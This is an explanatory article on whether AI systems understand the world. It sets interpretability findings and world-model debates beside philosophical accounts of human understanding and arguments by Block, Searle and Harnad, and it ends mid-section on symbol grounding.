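# Do AI systems understand the world? Internal structure and human understanding

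## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), cognitive scientists and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems understand the world. The dispute mostly concerns neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large collections of numbers to fit data. Some of these networks are trained only to predict the next word in a text or the next move in a game. Yet researchers find structure inside them that resembles what the text or game is about, such as the location of places on the globe or the position of pieces on a board. They disagree about whether having such structure means that a system understands anything.

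One experiment has drawn both reactions. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that they could read the position on the board from the network's internal numbers. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2023) took this as compelling evidence that language models build models of the world, and concluded that to some extent they understand it. In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, the experimenters had likened their network to a crow that has overheard many games and formed a representation of the board that people can interpret and alter, but they declined to comment on whether such a crow understands what it hears.

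Ng qualified his conclusion by saying that there is "no widely agreed-upon, scientific test for whether a system really understands", so he considers the question philosophical. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher who tests what AI models have learned, similarly said in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that his field has no consensus on what understanding would mean.

Internal structure seems relevant because many people think human understanding involves mental models of the world. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) grants that the word "understanding" is ill-defined, but writes that "one thing that seems key to human understanding is having mental 'world models'". She means compressed models of how parts of the world work, which capture cause and effect and which a person can run mentally to make predictions.

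### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and they start out random. During training, the network makes these predictions over an enormous quantity of text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. To write text, the trained model picks a likely token, adds it to the input and repeats the step. A network that predicts game moves works the same way, with moves in place of tokens.

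The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from those of the layer before, and the last layer's output yields the probabilities. Researchers call the numbers the layers compute "activations". The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations differ with every input, so researchers look at the activations to learn how a network represents a particular story or game.

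Prediction might favour keeping some record of the situation that a text describes. Andreas, in *Language Models as World Models*, uses an old example in which Janet and Penny are shopping for a present for Jack. Janet suggests a top, and Penny objects that Jack already has one and begins another sentence, "He will". A system that keeps track of who owns what has a better chance of finishing that sentence sensibly. It is an empirical question whether training on prediction produces such records or only clever substitutes for them. Today's commercial models are also trained further after the prediction stage, including by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things out and receives rewards for success.

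### Pressure, barometers and storms

A predictor can do well without capturing any of the causal structure of its domain, which is the set of facts about which variables would change if something from outside changed others. A standard example in philosophy involves air pressure, a barometer and storms, and invented numbers make it exact.

Suppose the air pressure is low on 30 days out of 100, and storms follow on 24 of those 30. On the other 70 days the pressure is high, and storms follow on 7. The barometer works perfectly, so it reads "low" only on the 30 low-pressure days. An observer can learn a good deal from it, because the chance of a storm is 24/30, or 80%, after a low reading and 7/70, or 10%, after a high one.

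Now suppose someone forces the needle to "low" or "high" each morning by coin toss. The days with the needle at "low" then have the same mix of weather as any others, so the chance of a storm on them is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. With the needle forced to "high", the chance is also 0.31. The reading predicted storms only because the pressure caused both, so it now has no predictive value. By contrast, if nothing else drives both pressure and storms, lowering the pressure itself on days chosen by coin toss would bring storms on 80% of them.

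The coin matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out, an experimenter who set the needle to match the true pressure would preserve the correlation even though the needle still caused nothing. The change must also affect the outcome only through the variable the experimenter means to change. If patients recover because taking any pill cheers them up, their recovery is no evidence for the drug. Philosophers and statisticians call a change that meets conditions like these an intervention.

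In *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions by the information needed to answer them. Questions of association concern what can be inferred about one thing from observing another, as in P(storm | reading = low), which is 0.8 here. Questions of intervention concern what happens when someone acts. Pearl writes them with a "do", as in P(storm | do(reading = low)), which is 0.31. Counterfactual questions concern how a particular case would have gone if something had been different. Someone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but being able to answer those two is not enough to answer counterfactual ones.

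The weather example shows why even perfect experiments leave counterfactual questions open. Suppose the pressure was low yesterday and a storm came, and we want to know whether it would have come under high pressure. Experimenters who could control the pressure would find storms on 80 of every 100 days with the pressure forced low and on 10 of every 100 with it forced high. Those 10 might be days so humid that a storm comes at either pressure, in which case one in eight of the low-pressure storms would also have come under high pressure. They might instead be unusual days on which only high pressure brings a storm, in which case none of the low-pressure storms would have come under high pressure. The experimental results are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart takes some knowledge of the mechanism behind each storm.

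Neural networks have made the barometer mistake in practice. Mitchell describes a network, trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, that appeared to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy. In its training data, photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. The ruler was a good predictor in that data, but it does not influence a lesion, just as a barometer's needle does not influence the weather.

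Language models run no experiments while they learn from a fixed body of text, but the text itself contains causal information. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) observes that text is full of actions and their consequences. For example, a sentence reporting that someone jammed a barometer and the storm came anyway carries information about an intervention. Pearl's hierarchy rules out deriving causal answers from correlations alone, but this doesn't settle the matter against language models, because it doesn't determine how much causal information the training text supplies or how much of it a network retains.

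### Causes in the network and causes in the world

The word "causal" has a second use in this field, and people easily confuse the two. Researchers who study the insides of networks call a representation causal when it affects the network's output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, illustrate this with a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Its developers found a single unit whose activation tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative reviews when they held that unit at zero and positive reviews when they held it at one.

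The experiment shows that the unit helps to steer the text, but not that the network represents what makes customers pleased or angry, or how their mood would change if the product were better. Similarly, a network trained on weather bulletins might have an activation that tracks the barometer reading. If researchers push that activation towards "low" and the network starts to forecast storms, the representation has causal effects inside the network. The network could still make a wrong forecast when the needle is jammed, because it treats the reading as the cause of the weather. Conversely, Li and colleagues note that a network may hold an accurate model of its subject in activations that the later layers never use.

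### Senses of "world model"

In 1943 Kenneth Craik proposed that minds carry small-scale models of reality and use them to anticipate events. AI researchers now use the term "world model" much more broadly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and Zhu finds the term applied to video generators, learned simulators and systems that choose actions. Many of these are whole products built to imitate an environment. The dispute over understanding is instead about an internal representation of the states of some domain, which researchers look for inside a network built for another purpose. A state is everything about the domain at a given moment that determines what can happen next, such as the position on a game board.

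In the weakest useful sense, a world model is a map of the current state. Li and colleagues deliberately use this sense, which does not require a system to work out the results of actions. They do require examining the system's internals. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, and they see little point in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

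Stronger senses of the term add change over time, and then causes. Mitchell describes a scale devised by Andreas that uses models of the solar system as examples. A printed map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that. Neither can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Answering that question requires a simulator that includes gravity.

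A model that predicts change is not necessarily a causal model. A program that forecasts tomorrow's storms from today's barometer reading can be quite accurate, but its forecasts will fail if somebody moves the needle by hand. Reinforcement-learning researchers require more of a world model, which they define as something that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Even so, such a model may be reliable only for the kinds of action it was trained on. The Shanghai group raises a related problem with video generators, which can produce strikingly realistic futures but lose track of hidden objects or of what an action would do. When Mitchell applied Andreas's scale to language models in 2025, she found evidence for maps and, in how the models track who does what in a story, for something like orreries. She found little evidence for detailed causal simulation.

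### How language researchers divided

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, described the debate around the time of ChatGPT's release. They wrote that AI researchers had broadly agreed until a few years earlier that their systems did not understand the data they processed, and that large language models ended this agreement. Those who thought these models understood pointed to their fluency and to scores on language tests that often equalled or surpassed people's. Some also argued that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts, which a network could in principle learn from text. Opponents replied that such models learn the form of language without its meaning, as when a model uses the word "tickle" without ever having felt one. They also attributed people's readiness to see a mind behind any humanlike sentence to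 the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot.

High test scores are hard to interpret. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test in which it had to pick which of two statements fitted an argument. Other researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the statements hinted at the answer. When they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT did about as well as random guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer suspected that many subtler cues remained undetected, and that a test suited to people might not suit a system that can store so many correlations. They thought human understanding rests instead on concepts that include causal knowledge, and compared it to the step from Ptolemy's epicycles to Newton's gravity. But they did not rule out that correlations on a large enough scale could achieve the same results, or amount to a new, nonhuman kind of understanding.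 They judged that GPT-3 and its contemporaries lacked humanlike concepts, but later models are far more capable.

Mitchell and Krakauer also cited a survey in which the field split almost in half. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language software, whether some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also had access to images or other sensory data. Mitchell and Krakauer report 480 respondents, the number who completed the survey, but the published percentages cover only the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues.

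Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should, so two people could answer differently because they used the word differently, even if they expected the same of the machines. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Because Americans were heavily overrepresented among the respondents, the field as a whole was probably somewhat more sceptical than the even split suggests.

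A later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), gives weak evidence that opinion has shifted. It collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from researchers in several fields, including neuroscience and cognitive science. Only 29% of respondents called current language-model systems intelligent. But when asked to tick what these systems lacked, just 36% ticked language understanding, which Højer and colleagues read as a change since 2022. Leaving a box unticked is poor evidence that a respondent thinks the systems have that ability, since nearly half also left embodiment unticked, and ChatGPT has no body. There was more agreement about measurement, with 62% saying that no existing test adequately measures intelligence.

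### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Philosophical argument can establish what understanding requires, and so which experimental results would matter. If nobody can understand rain without having felt it, then no discovery about its activations could show that a network trained only on text understands rain. If understanding is a grasp of what depends on what, as many philosophers hold, such discoveries could be strong evidence of it. Mathematicians can prove that, under certain assumptions, any agent competent at a wide enough range of tasks must have a model of its environment. The remaining question is whether real systems meet those assumptions.

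Researchers inspect one network at a time. They could find out whether the weather network encodes air pressure by using a probe, a simple function trained to read a chosen property off the activations. They could test whether its forecasts depend on that encoding by using an activation edit, a deliberate change to the activations. To learn how the network would cope with a jammed barometer, they would have to try it on cases unlike its training data. In such cases, a network that has captured the general rule and one that relies on heuristics, shortcuts that work over a limited range, can give different answers even if they agreed on every familiar case.

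Tests of deployed language models cover the systems people use, but experimenters lose much of their control because they seldom know whether the training text contained the test questions or similar ones. Case studies of explanation and proof examine what teachers and colleagues accept as signs of understanding in one another. A person's good explanation is strong evidence of understanding partly because explaining something well is hard without understanding it. Researchers cannot assume the same of a machine that has read millions of explanations.

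## What philosophers require of human understanding

People claim to understand sentences, friends, car engines and why the bread failed to rise. Philosophers have written about all of these, and Henri Poincaré and Karl Popper asked what it takes to understand a proof or a theory. Most recent accounts start with understanding why something happened, then turn to what it takes to understand a whole phenomenon, such as an economy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, like much of the literature, calls this "objectual understanding".

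Understanding seems to take more than knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), knowledge can be easy to get and can come in isolated pieces. Someone who opens their eyes can learn that it is raining without knowing why, or when it will stop. Understanding seems to require connecting a fact to others, and philosophers disagree about what those connections are and what a person must be able to do with them.

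### A fire and its cause

Stephen Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* retells a case that Duncan Pritchard devised. A family comes home to find their house burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief blames faulty wiring. The boy believes him and, because the chief is a reliable source, now knows that faulty wiring caused the fire. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Suppose he also cannot say what would have prevented this one. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why the house burned down but does not understand why.

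The boy knows the cause and still seems not to understand, which conflicts with one of the oldest accounts of understanding. For Aristotle, a person with *episteme* grasps a thing's cause. Earlier scholars translated the word as "knowledge", but several now translate it as "understanding". In Peter Lipton's modern version of the account, a person who knows that something happened needs only knowledge of its causes, not "superknowledge", to understand why it happened.

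Grimm defends the traditional account by distinguishing two ways of knowing a cause. A person can merely accept the sentence "the house burned down because of faulty wiring" on good authority, or they can see how the wiring and the fire are related, so that they realise a difference in one would have made a difference to the other. Grimm compares this to arithmetic. Someone who trusts a calculator knows that 207 + 86 = 293, but may not see that the sum could not have come out differently. Telling them that the answer is *necessarily* 293 only gives them another sentence to accept. According to Grimm, the boy fails to see that with sound wiring the house would still be standing, other things being equal. If he did see it, Grimm would credit him with some understanding.

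Pritchard also requires some conception of how faulty wiring leads to a fire. Grimm replies that knowing the mechanism deepens understanding but isn't needed for it. A cook understands that her eyes are watering because she is chopping onions. A chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible understands more, and can predict that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect. If understanding required the chemistry, it might also require the underlying physics, and people would not understand most of what they think they do. An example from Bradford Skow, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports Pritchard's side. Someone may know that litmus paper turned red because it was in acid, yet not understand why it turned red until they appreciate how acid does this. The two sides can agree on what the cook and the chemist each know but disagree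 about how much of that knowledge counts as understanding, so it is more informative to ask how much someone understands than whether they do.

### Questions, models and abilities

James Woodward's work on causal explanation suggests measuring how much someone understands by which "what if things had been different?" questions they can answer. For example, would the house have burned if an electrician had replaced the cable, or if a fuse had cut the current? The chief can answer dozens of such questions and the boy none. By the same measure, a forecaster who thinks the barometer causes the weather understands little about storms.

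Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, applies the same idea to whole systems, using diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. A person who accepts such a diagram only because an expert says it is accurate does not yet understand the system. They must be able to work out how changing one variable would or would not affect the others.

Some of these connections are not causal. When Socrates died, Xanthippe became a widow, but his death did not cause her widowhood in the way it might have caused her grief. Jaegwon Kim therefore spoke more broadly of dependence, and Grimm accepts "knowledge of dependencies" as another name for his own view. Dellsén builds on this idea in *Beyond Explanation*, where a person understands a phenomenon if they grasp a "sufficiently accurate and comprehensive" model of its dependency relations. He defines a model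 as a structure together with a key that links its parts to parts of the phenomenon. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe how two quantities rise and fall together, but they become a model of wildlife only when someone specifies that one quantity stands for the number of predators and the other for the number of prey.

On Dellsén's account, the boy has a model with a single arrow, from wiring to fire. The arrow is accurate, but the model leaves out almost everything else, including the heat through which the wiring caused the fire and the fuse that could have prevented it. A good model also records what does *not* depend on what. If there was a thunderstorm on the same night, learning that the storm played no part would improve the boy's model, even though this fact would not explain the fire. Dellsén therefore denies that understanding a phenomenon always requires an explanation of it.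 He also holds that how good a model must be depends on the context, so a neighbour might count as understanding the fire when an insurance investigator with the same model would not.

Alison Hills puts more weight on what a person can do with an explanation. In her view, someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusions in similar cases. In her example, someone learns from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because of the suffering that modern farming causes. If they have no answer when asked about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, they do not understand why it is wrong. Similarly, the boy could repeat the chief's sentence, but he could not explain it or work out that a neighbour with the same wiring is in danger.

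Hills's account would exclude some people whom Grimm might include, such as a mechanic who anticipates what every adjustment will do to an engine but cannot put any of it into words. Hills lists giving explanations among the abilities that understanding involves, whereas Grimm argues, in later work cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that understanding can be inarticulate. The difference matters for machines because one network could have an accurate model that it never puts into words, and another could produce good explanations without such a model.

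Other philosophers doubt that these abilities add anything to knowledge. Emily Sullivan points out that a driver who knows the light is red must already be able to tell red from green. Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding is knowledge of a correct explanation, and that the abilities involved are the ordinary ones scientists use to test explanations against each other. Testing for understanding doesn't require settling this dispute, since both sides expect someone who understands well to have the abilities.

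Henk de Regt, writing about science, asks whether a person can use a theory. He calls a theory intelligible to a scientist if she can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculation. Someone who thinks of a gas as a swarm of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. The boy has no theory of electricity that would let him see, in the same way, that too much current in a thin cable will heat it. De Regt also insists that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

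Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher held that understanding comes from unification. Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of facts that people have to accept without explanation. The kinetic theory of gases derives both how gases respond to pressure and how fast they diffuse from the same laws of mechanics. Kitcher emphasised using the same few patterns of argument to derive many conclusions. For both, the boy's trouble is that he cannot connect the fire with the glow of a toaster or the melting of a fuse, although all three happen because electric current heats what it flows through.

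Unification alone does not obviously distinguish causes from effects. Someone who knows how barometers work can derive the air pressure from the reading as easily as the reading from the pressure, but only the pressure explains the reading. Kitcher replied that a system of arguments running from causes to effects unifies more facts overall. Philosophers who start from dependency do not need this reply, because they also require a person to grasp which way the dependence runs.

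### What "grasp" adds to belief

Many of these accounts rely on the word "grasp", which Dellsén openly uses as a placeholder for whatever relation holds between a mind and a model. The word is hard to replace with a list of further facts the boy must know, because he could learn those by rote too. If the chief taught him the answers to ten what-if questions, he could recite them and still be unable to answer an eleventh.

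In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) tries to identify the missing relation. One of his examples is a physics student learning why a block slides down a frictionless slope. Gravity pulls the block straight down, but the block moves along the slope. If the block has weight W and the slope makes an angle θ with the horizontal, the weight presses the block into the slope with a force of W cos θ and pulls it along the slope with a force of W sin θ. The slope pushes back with a force of W cos θ, which cancels the pressing and leaves only the pull along the slope.

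A student who has drilled this problem may draw the slope's push correctly in every exam question about slopes. She believes the correct explanation and has excellent grounds for it, so by ordinary standards she knows it. But she may have no idea where the corresponding force acts when a ladder leans against a wall. Strevens concludes that she does not fully grasp the kind of force involved.

He proposes that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. Their grasp improves as they make fewer mistakes and handle a wider variety of cases. Recognition need not involve the senses, since working out that 41 is prime also counts. It also doesn't require a definition. Dog owners grasp what a dog is because they can tell dogs from other animals, even if they have no theory of what makes something a dog.

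Strevens allows people to use instruments to recognise something, but not to rely on other people's expertise. In the post-war decades, physicists hired workers to look through thousands of photographs from particle accelerators for the tracks of protons and other particles. Some of them became very good at it without learning any physics. Strevens argues that they had little grasp of what a proton is because they could not have produced the photographs or picked out protons without someone else's preparation.

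Strevens refines the proposal in response to a further case. He invents the word "thrime" for a prime number between 15 and 30. Someone who has memorised only the list 17, 19, 23, 29 can recognise every thrime but barely grasps what a thrime is. Strevens therefore requires that the knowledge and abilities a person uses to recognise a property also be what enables them to think about it. The person with the list fails this requirement because they think about thrimes using the word but recognise them using the four memorised numbers, and the two are almost unrelated.

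In the fire case, the boy would need to be able to recognise both faulty wiring and the causal relation between such wiring and fires. Strevens only sketches how his proposal would work for causal relations. This is a considerable gap, because most of the other accounts say that relations of this kind are what a person who understands has grasped. Strevens also deliberately treats grasp as only a first step towards understanding. A child who has just learned the definition of a prime number grasps the property firmly but can do almost nothing with it.

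### Truth and luck

Many philosophers hold that people can understand something only if their beliefs about it are at least mostly true. Scientific practice poses a problem for this view, because scientists often use models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, implies that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. The law helps people understand gases, even though it falsely assumes that molecules exert no forces on each other at a distance.

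Catherine Elgin compares an idealised model to a paint sample that differs slightly from the colour on the wall but still shows what the colour is like. She concludes that understanding can depart from the truth. Angela Potochnik agrees, because she thinks nature is too complex for scientists to describe without distortion. But Strevens thinks a good idealisation sets to zero only what makes no difference to the result. On his view, the gas law leaves out long-range forces and so correctly indicates that they do not matter here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that part of the disagreement is about what a scientist is explaining. Long-range forces may make no difference to whether a gas expanded but still affect exactly how it did so.

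False beliefs still limit understanding. Dellsén notes that someone can understand the phlogiston theory of heat perfectly and have only a limited understanding of heat, because the theory is radically false. Suppose the boy comes to think of electricity as a hot liquid that leaked from a cracked pipe. He will correctly say that shutting off the supply would have prevented the fire, but he may also expect to find a puddle. It seems reasonable to credit him with understanding only to the extent that his picture leads him to right answers. The same approach would suit a network whose internal model is partly wrong.

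Philosophers also disagree about whether people can understand something by luck. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every error in a bad history book into a truth. He thinks the reader could understand the history, since the resulting beliefs are accurate, fit together and seem well supported to the reader. Grimm objects that, by the same reasoning, a person could gain understanding from animal entrails that happened to indicate a real cause, so he requires a reliable connection between beliefs and the world. Pritchard and Hills take a middle position. They deny that a lie that happens to be true can produce understanding, but they accept that someone can understand why a fire started after happening to ask the only honest witness in a town full of liars.

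### Which conditions a machine could meet

A condition is functional if whether a system meets it depends only on the system's internal organisation and abilities. A machine can in principle meet functional conditions, whatever it is made of. The table separates the functional conditions in each account from the others.

| Account | Functional conditions | Conditions that depend on something else |
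|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of causes (Grimm) | Anticipating how a change in the cause would change the effect | True beliefs and a reliable connection to the world |
| Dependency model (Dellsén) | Having a model with enough detail, in a usable form | The model's accuracy, and whatever links its parts to things outside |
| What-if questions (Woodward) | Answering questions about a range of changes | The answers' truth |
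| Abilities (Hills) | Following, giving and applying explanations | The explanations' truth |
| Use of a theory (de Regt) | Seeing roughly what a theory implies without calculating | The theory's agreement with observation |
| Unification (Friedman, Kitcher) | Deriving many conclusions from few principles | The truth of what the person derives |
| Recognition (Strevens) | Telling instances from non-instances without other people's help | Whatever makes a thought about one property and not another |

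The conditions in the right-hand column do not exclude machines either. Suppose one network was trained on accurate records, and a computer fault happened to give another network exactly the same weights. The two would have the same organisation and abilities, but only the first would have the reliable connection to the world that Grimm requires. A machine can therefore meet his condition, although nobody could confirm this by examining the machine alone.

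Strevens goes further than most in treating people and equipment alike. He suggests his account might put eyes and ears "entirely on a par with artificial detectors", and he thinks a person who goes blind keeps their grasp of colours because they still know how to use working eyes. It is less clear how his ban on other people's help applies to a language model. A network that receives only text depends on descriptions people have written, much as the accelerator workers depended on photographs physicists had prepared. It could still test numbers for primality on its own.

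Other philosophers add conditions that are not functional and might exclude machines altogether. McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, argues that people grasp something by matching what they think with what they experience, and that this is a matter of conscious experience, not inference. Some philosophers hold more generally that understanding requires consciousness. Grimm counts "seeing" how a cause and its effect are related as a kind of ability, which people characteristically show by answering what-if questions, although the word "seeing" could suggest that he also requires consciousness.

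### How well people understand ordinary things

It would be easy to set these conditions so high that few people met them. In a study published in 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own understanding of everyday devices. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zip and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, in which each step had to cause the next, answered a question that required knowing how the item worked, and read an expert's explanation. Finally they rated their understanding again on the same scale.

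The ratings went down. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for other kinds of knowledge, such as national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) studied the same question in children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. Later researchers have also found the illusion in children and in adult experts.

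These ratings measure people's confidence, so they are only indirect evidence of what people know. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports that explaining one thing also lowers people's confidence that they understand unrelated things. Part of the drop may therefore come from a general loss of confidence rather than from discovering a particular gap. People may also misread the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but only wants to know how to connect a phone to it. Similarly, a participant who rates their understanding of a zip highly may be thinking of how to use one. Another possible cause of high ratings, according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, is that people feel they already know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an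 AI system.

Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes laypeople's explanations as remarkably coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that scientists may not be so different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) likewise argues that scientists may overestimate how deeply they understand their own subjects. But according to Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, people do have a skeletal framework of expectations about how things work, from which they improvise more detailed theories when they need them. They also know how to judge and rely on other people's expertise.

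### A fair human standard

Ordinary people understand most devices only in outline, so it would be unfair to deny that a machine understands zips because it cannot fully explain how they work. A fairer test would take one topic at a time and compare the machine with people already thought to understand it. For everyday matters, the test would be whether the machine can identify the cause of an event and say what common changes would do. If the claim is that a machine understands bridges as an engineer does, it should be compared with engineers. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (Khalifa, Islam and colleagues, 2022) argues that philosophical accounts of understanding have consequences for how someone who understands should reason, and that researchers can compare those consequences with how people actually reason. These accounts can therefore supply the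 test questions.

Comparisons between people and machines should also give both the same help. Outside the laboratory, people constantly rely on experts and reference books, so a person with a library shouldn't be compared with a machine without one, or vice versa.

Neither people nor AI systems should be credited with understanding just because they say they understand. Linda Zagzebski argues that nobody can understand something without understanding that they understand it. Even if she is right, the experiments show that people often feel they understand when they do not. Grimm also argues that people can learn less from reflection about whether they understand than many philosophers suppose, partly because understanding requires a reliable connection to the world that they cannot check just by examining their own thoughts.

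Finally, the questions should include unfamiliar cases, because rote learning can look like understanding on familiar ones. A good car mechanic can make sense of an engine she has never seen. A machine would meet the ordinary standard for understanding bicycles if it matched typical cyclists on what-if questions about them, including questions about designs and faults that its training data did not cover.

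## Arguments that understanding needs contact with the world

A machine that answered every what-if question correctly would pass the tests that many accounts of understanding suggest. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that it might still understand nothing, but they disagree about what it would lack. Ned Block's argument concerns how a machine produces its answers, and John Searle's is ultimately about consciousness. Other arguments concern grounding, whatever connects a symbol or an internal state to the thing it is about.

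### A machine that looks up its answers

People have long treated conversation as evidence of thought. Descartes held that no machine could arrange words to suit the endless variety of situations people can respond to, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues recount in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell them apart.

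In 1981 Block described a machine that would pass an hour-long version of this test. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers would write out and store every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. The machine would find a stored conversation that begins like the one so far and send its next line. Block argues that this machine would behave just like an intelligent speaker but would have no intelligence, because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. His argument is therefore about internal organisation, and giving the machine a camera would only add to what the programmers have to store.

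The table would be too large for anyone to build. If just ten words could sensibly follow at each point, a 200-word conversation could go 10²⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's machine only had to be conceivable, but its size matters when people compare it with real systems. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) notes that most language models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so they need some other way to predict the rest. He thinks this requires a grasp of meaning. But a large stock of heuristics might also predict much of the text, and finding out which a network uses requires looking inside it.

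Block's machine also shows the risk of inferring too much from success. *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026) defends the principle that similar behaviour in similar environments points to similar internal models. It cites as evidence an experiment in which language models predicted the results of neuroscience studies with 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for human experts. But Block's machine could match a person's answers without any model of neuroscience. A high score supports the claim that a network has such a model only to the extent that other explanations of the score are unlikely.

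### The Chinese room

Searle's thought experiment, published in 1980, puts a person in the computer's place. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rulebook specifies, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's.

Searle's premises are that the man understands no Chinese, and that a computer running the same program has nothing relevant that the man lacks. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He argues more generally that programs handle symbols by their form (syntax), whereas understanding involves their meaning (semantics), and that syntax alone does not produce semantics. Søgaard thinks this last claim is empirical and could turn out to be false.

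According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this assumes what Searle needs to prove. The processes the man carries out might amount to understanding that he has no access to, just as he has no access to most of what his brain does.

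The story also relies on an intuition about a process that nobody can really picture. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A man doing one operation per second would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. This is a reason to distrust the impression that nothing in the room could understand Chinese, though it doesn't show that something in the room would.

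In the robot reply, the computer has cameras and arms. Searle answered that the camera would just send the man more symbols, and that some of the symbols he passed out would move the arms without his knowing it. He added that the reply's supporters concede his main point by saying that understanding takes causal contact with the world as well as a program. They think the man in the original room lacks grounding, but Searle thinks grounding would not help him understand.

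### The consciousness requirement

Searle himself thought that understanding depends on the biological powers of brains. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, and he thought a simulated brain would likewise understand nothing. He later argued that a state is mental only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. This suggests a simpler argument: understanding requires the capacity for consciousness, computers lack that capacity, and so computers do not understand.

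The first premise has to be about a capacity for experience, because a translator who is fast asleep still understands French. The premise is supported mainly by people's own experience, since getting a joke or seeing why a proof works feels like something. But people often have this feeling when they understand something poorly, as the experiments on zips and can openers showed. Someone who accepts the premise can reply that the experience is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. The second premise is also hard to assess, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in machines.

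In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) largely set aside theories that make representation depend on basic conscious properties, because it is difficult to say whether an AI system could have them. If understanding requires consciousness, machines might not understand anything, however well they reason. That would still leave open whether a given machine has an accurate model of bridges or can work out what would make one fall, and researchers can investigate those questions without settling the one about consciousness.

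### Symbols defined by other symbols

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more characters. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Goldstein and Levinstein describe it as the question of how symbols could have meaning for the system itself, rather than only through the people who interpret them. Harnad argues that symbols gain no meaning merely from links to other meaningless symbols, and that a purely symbolic system has no other links. He concludes that such a system's symbols mean nothing to it.

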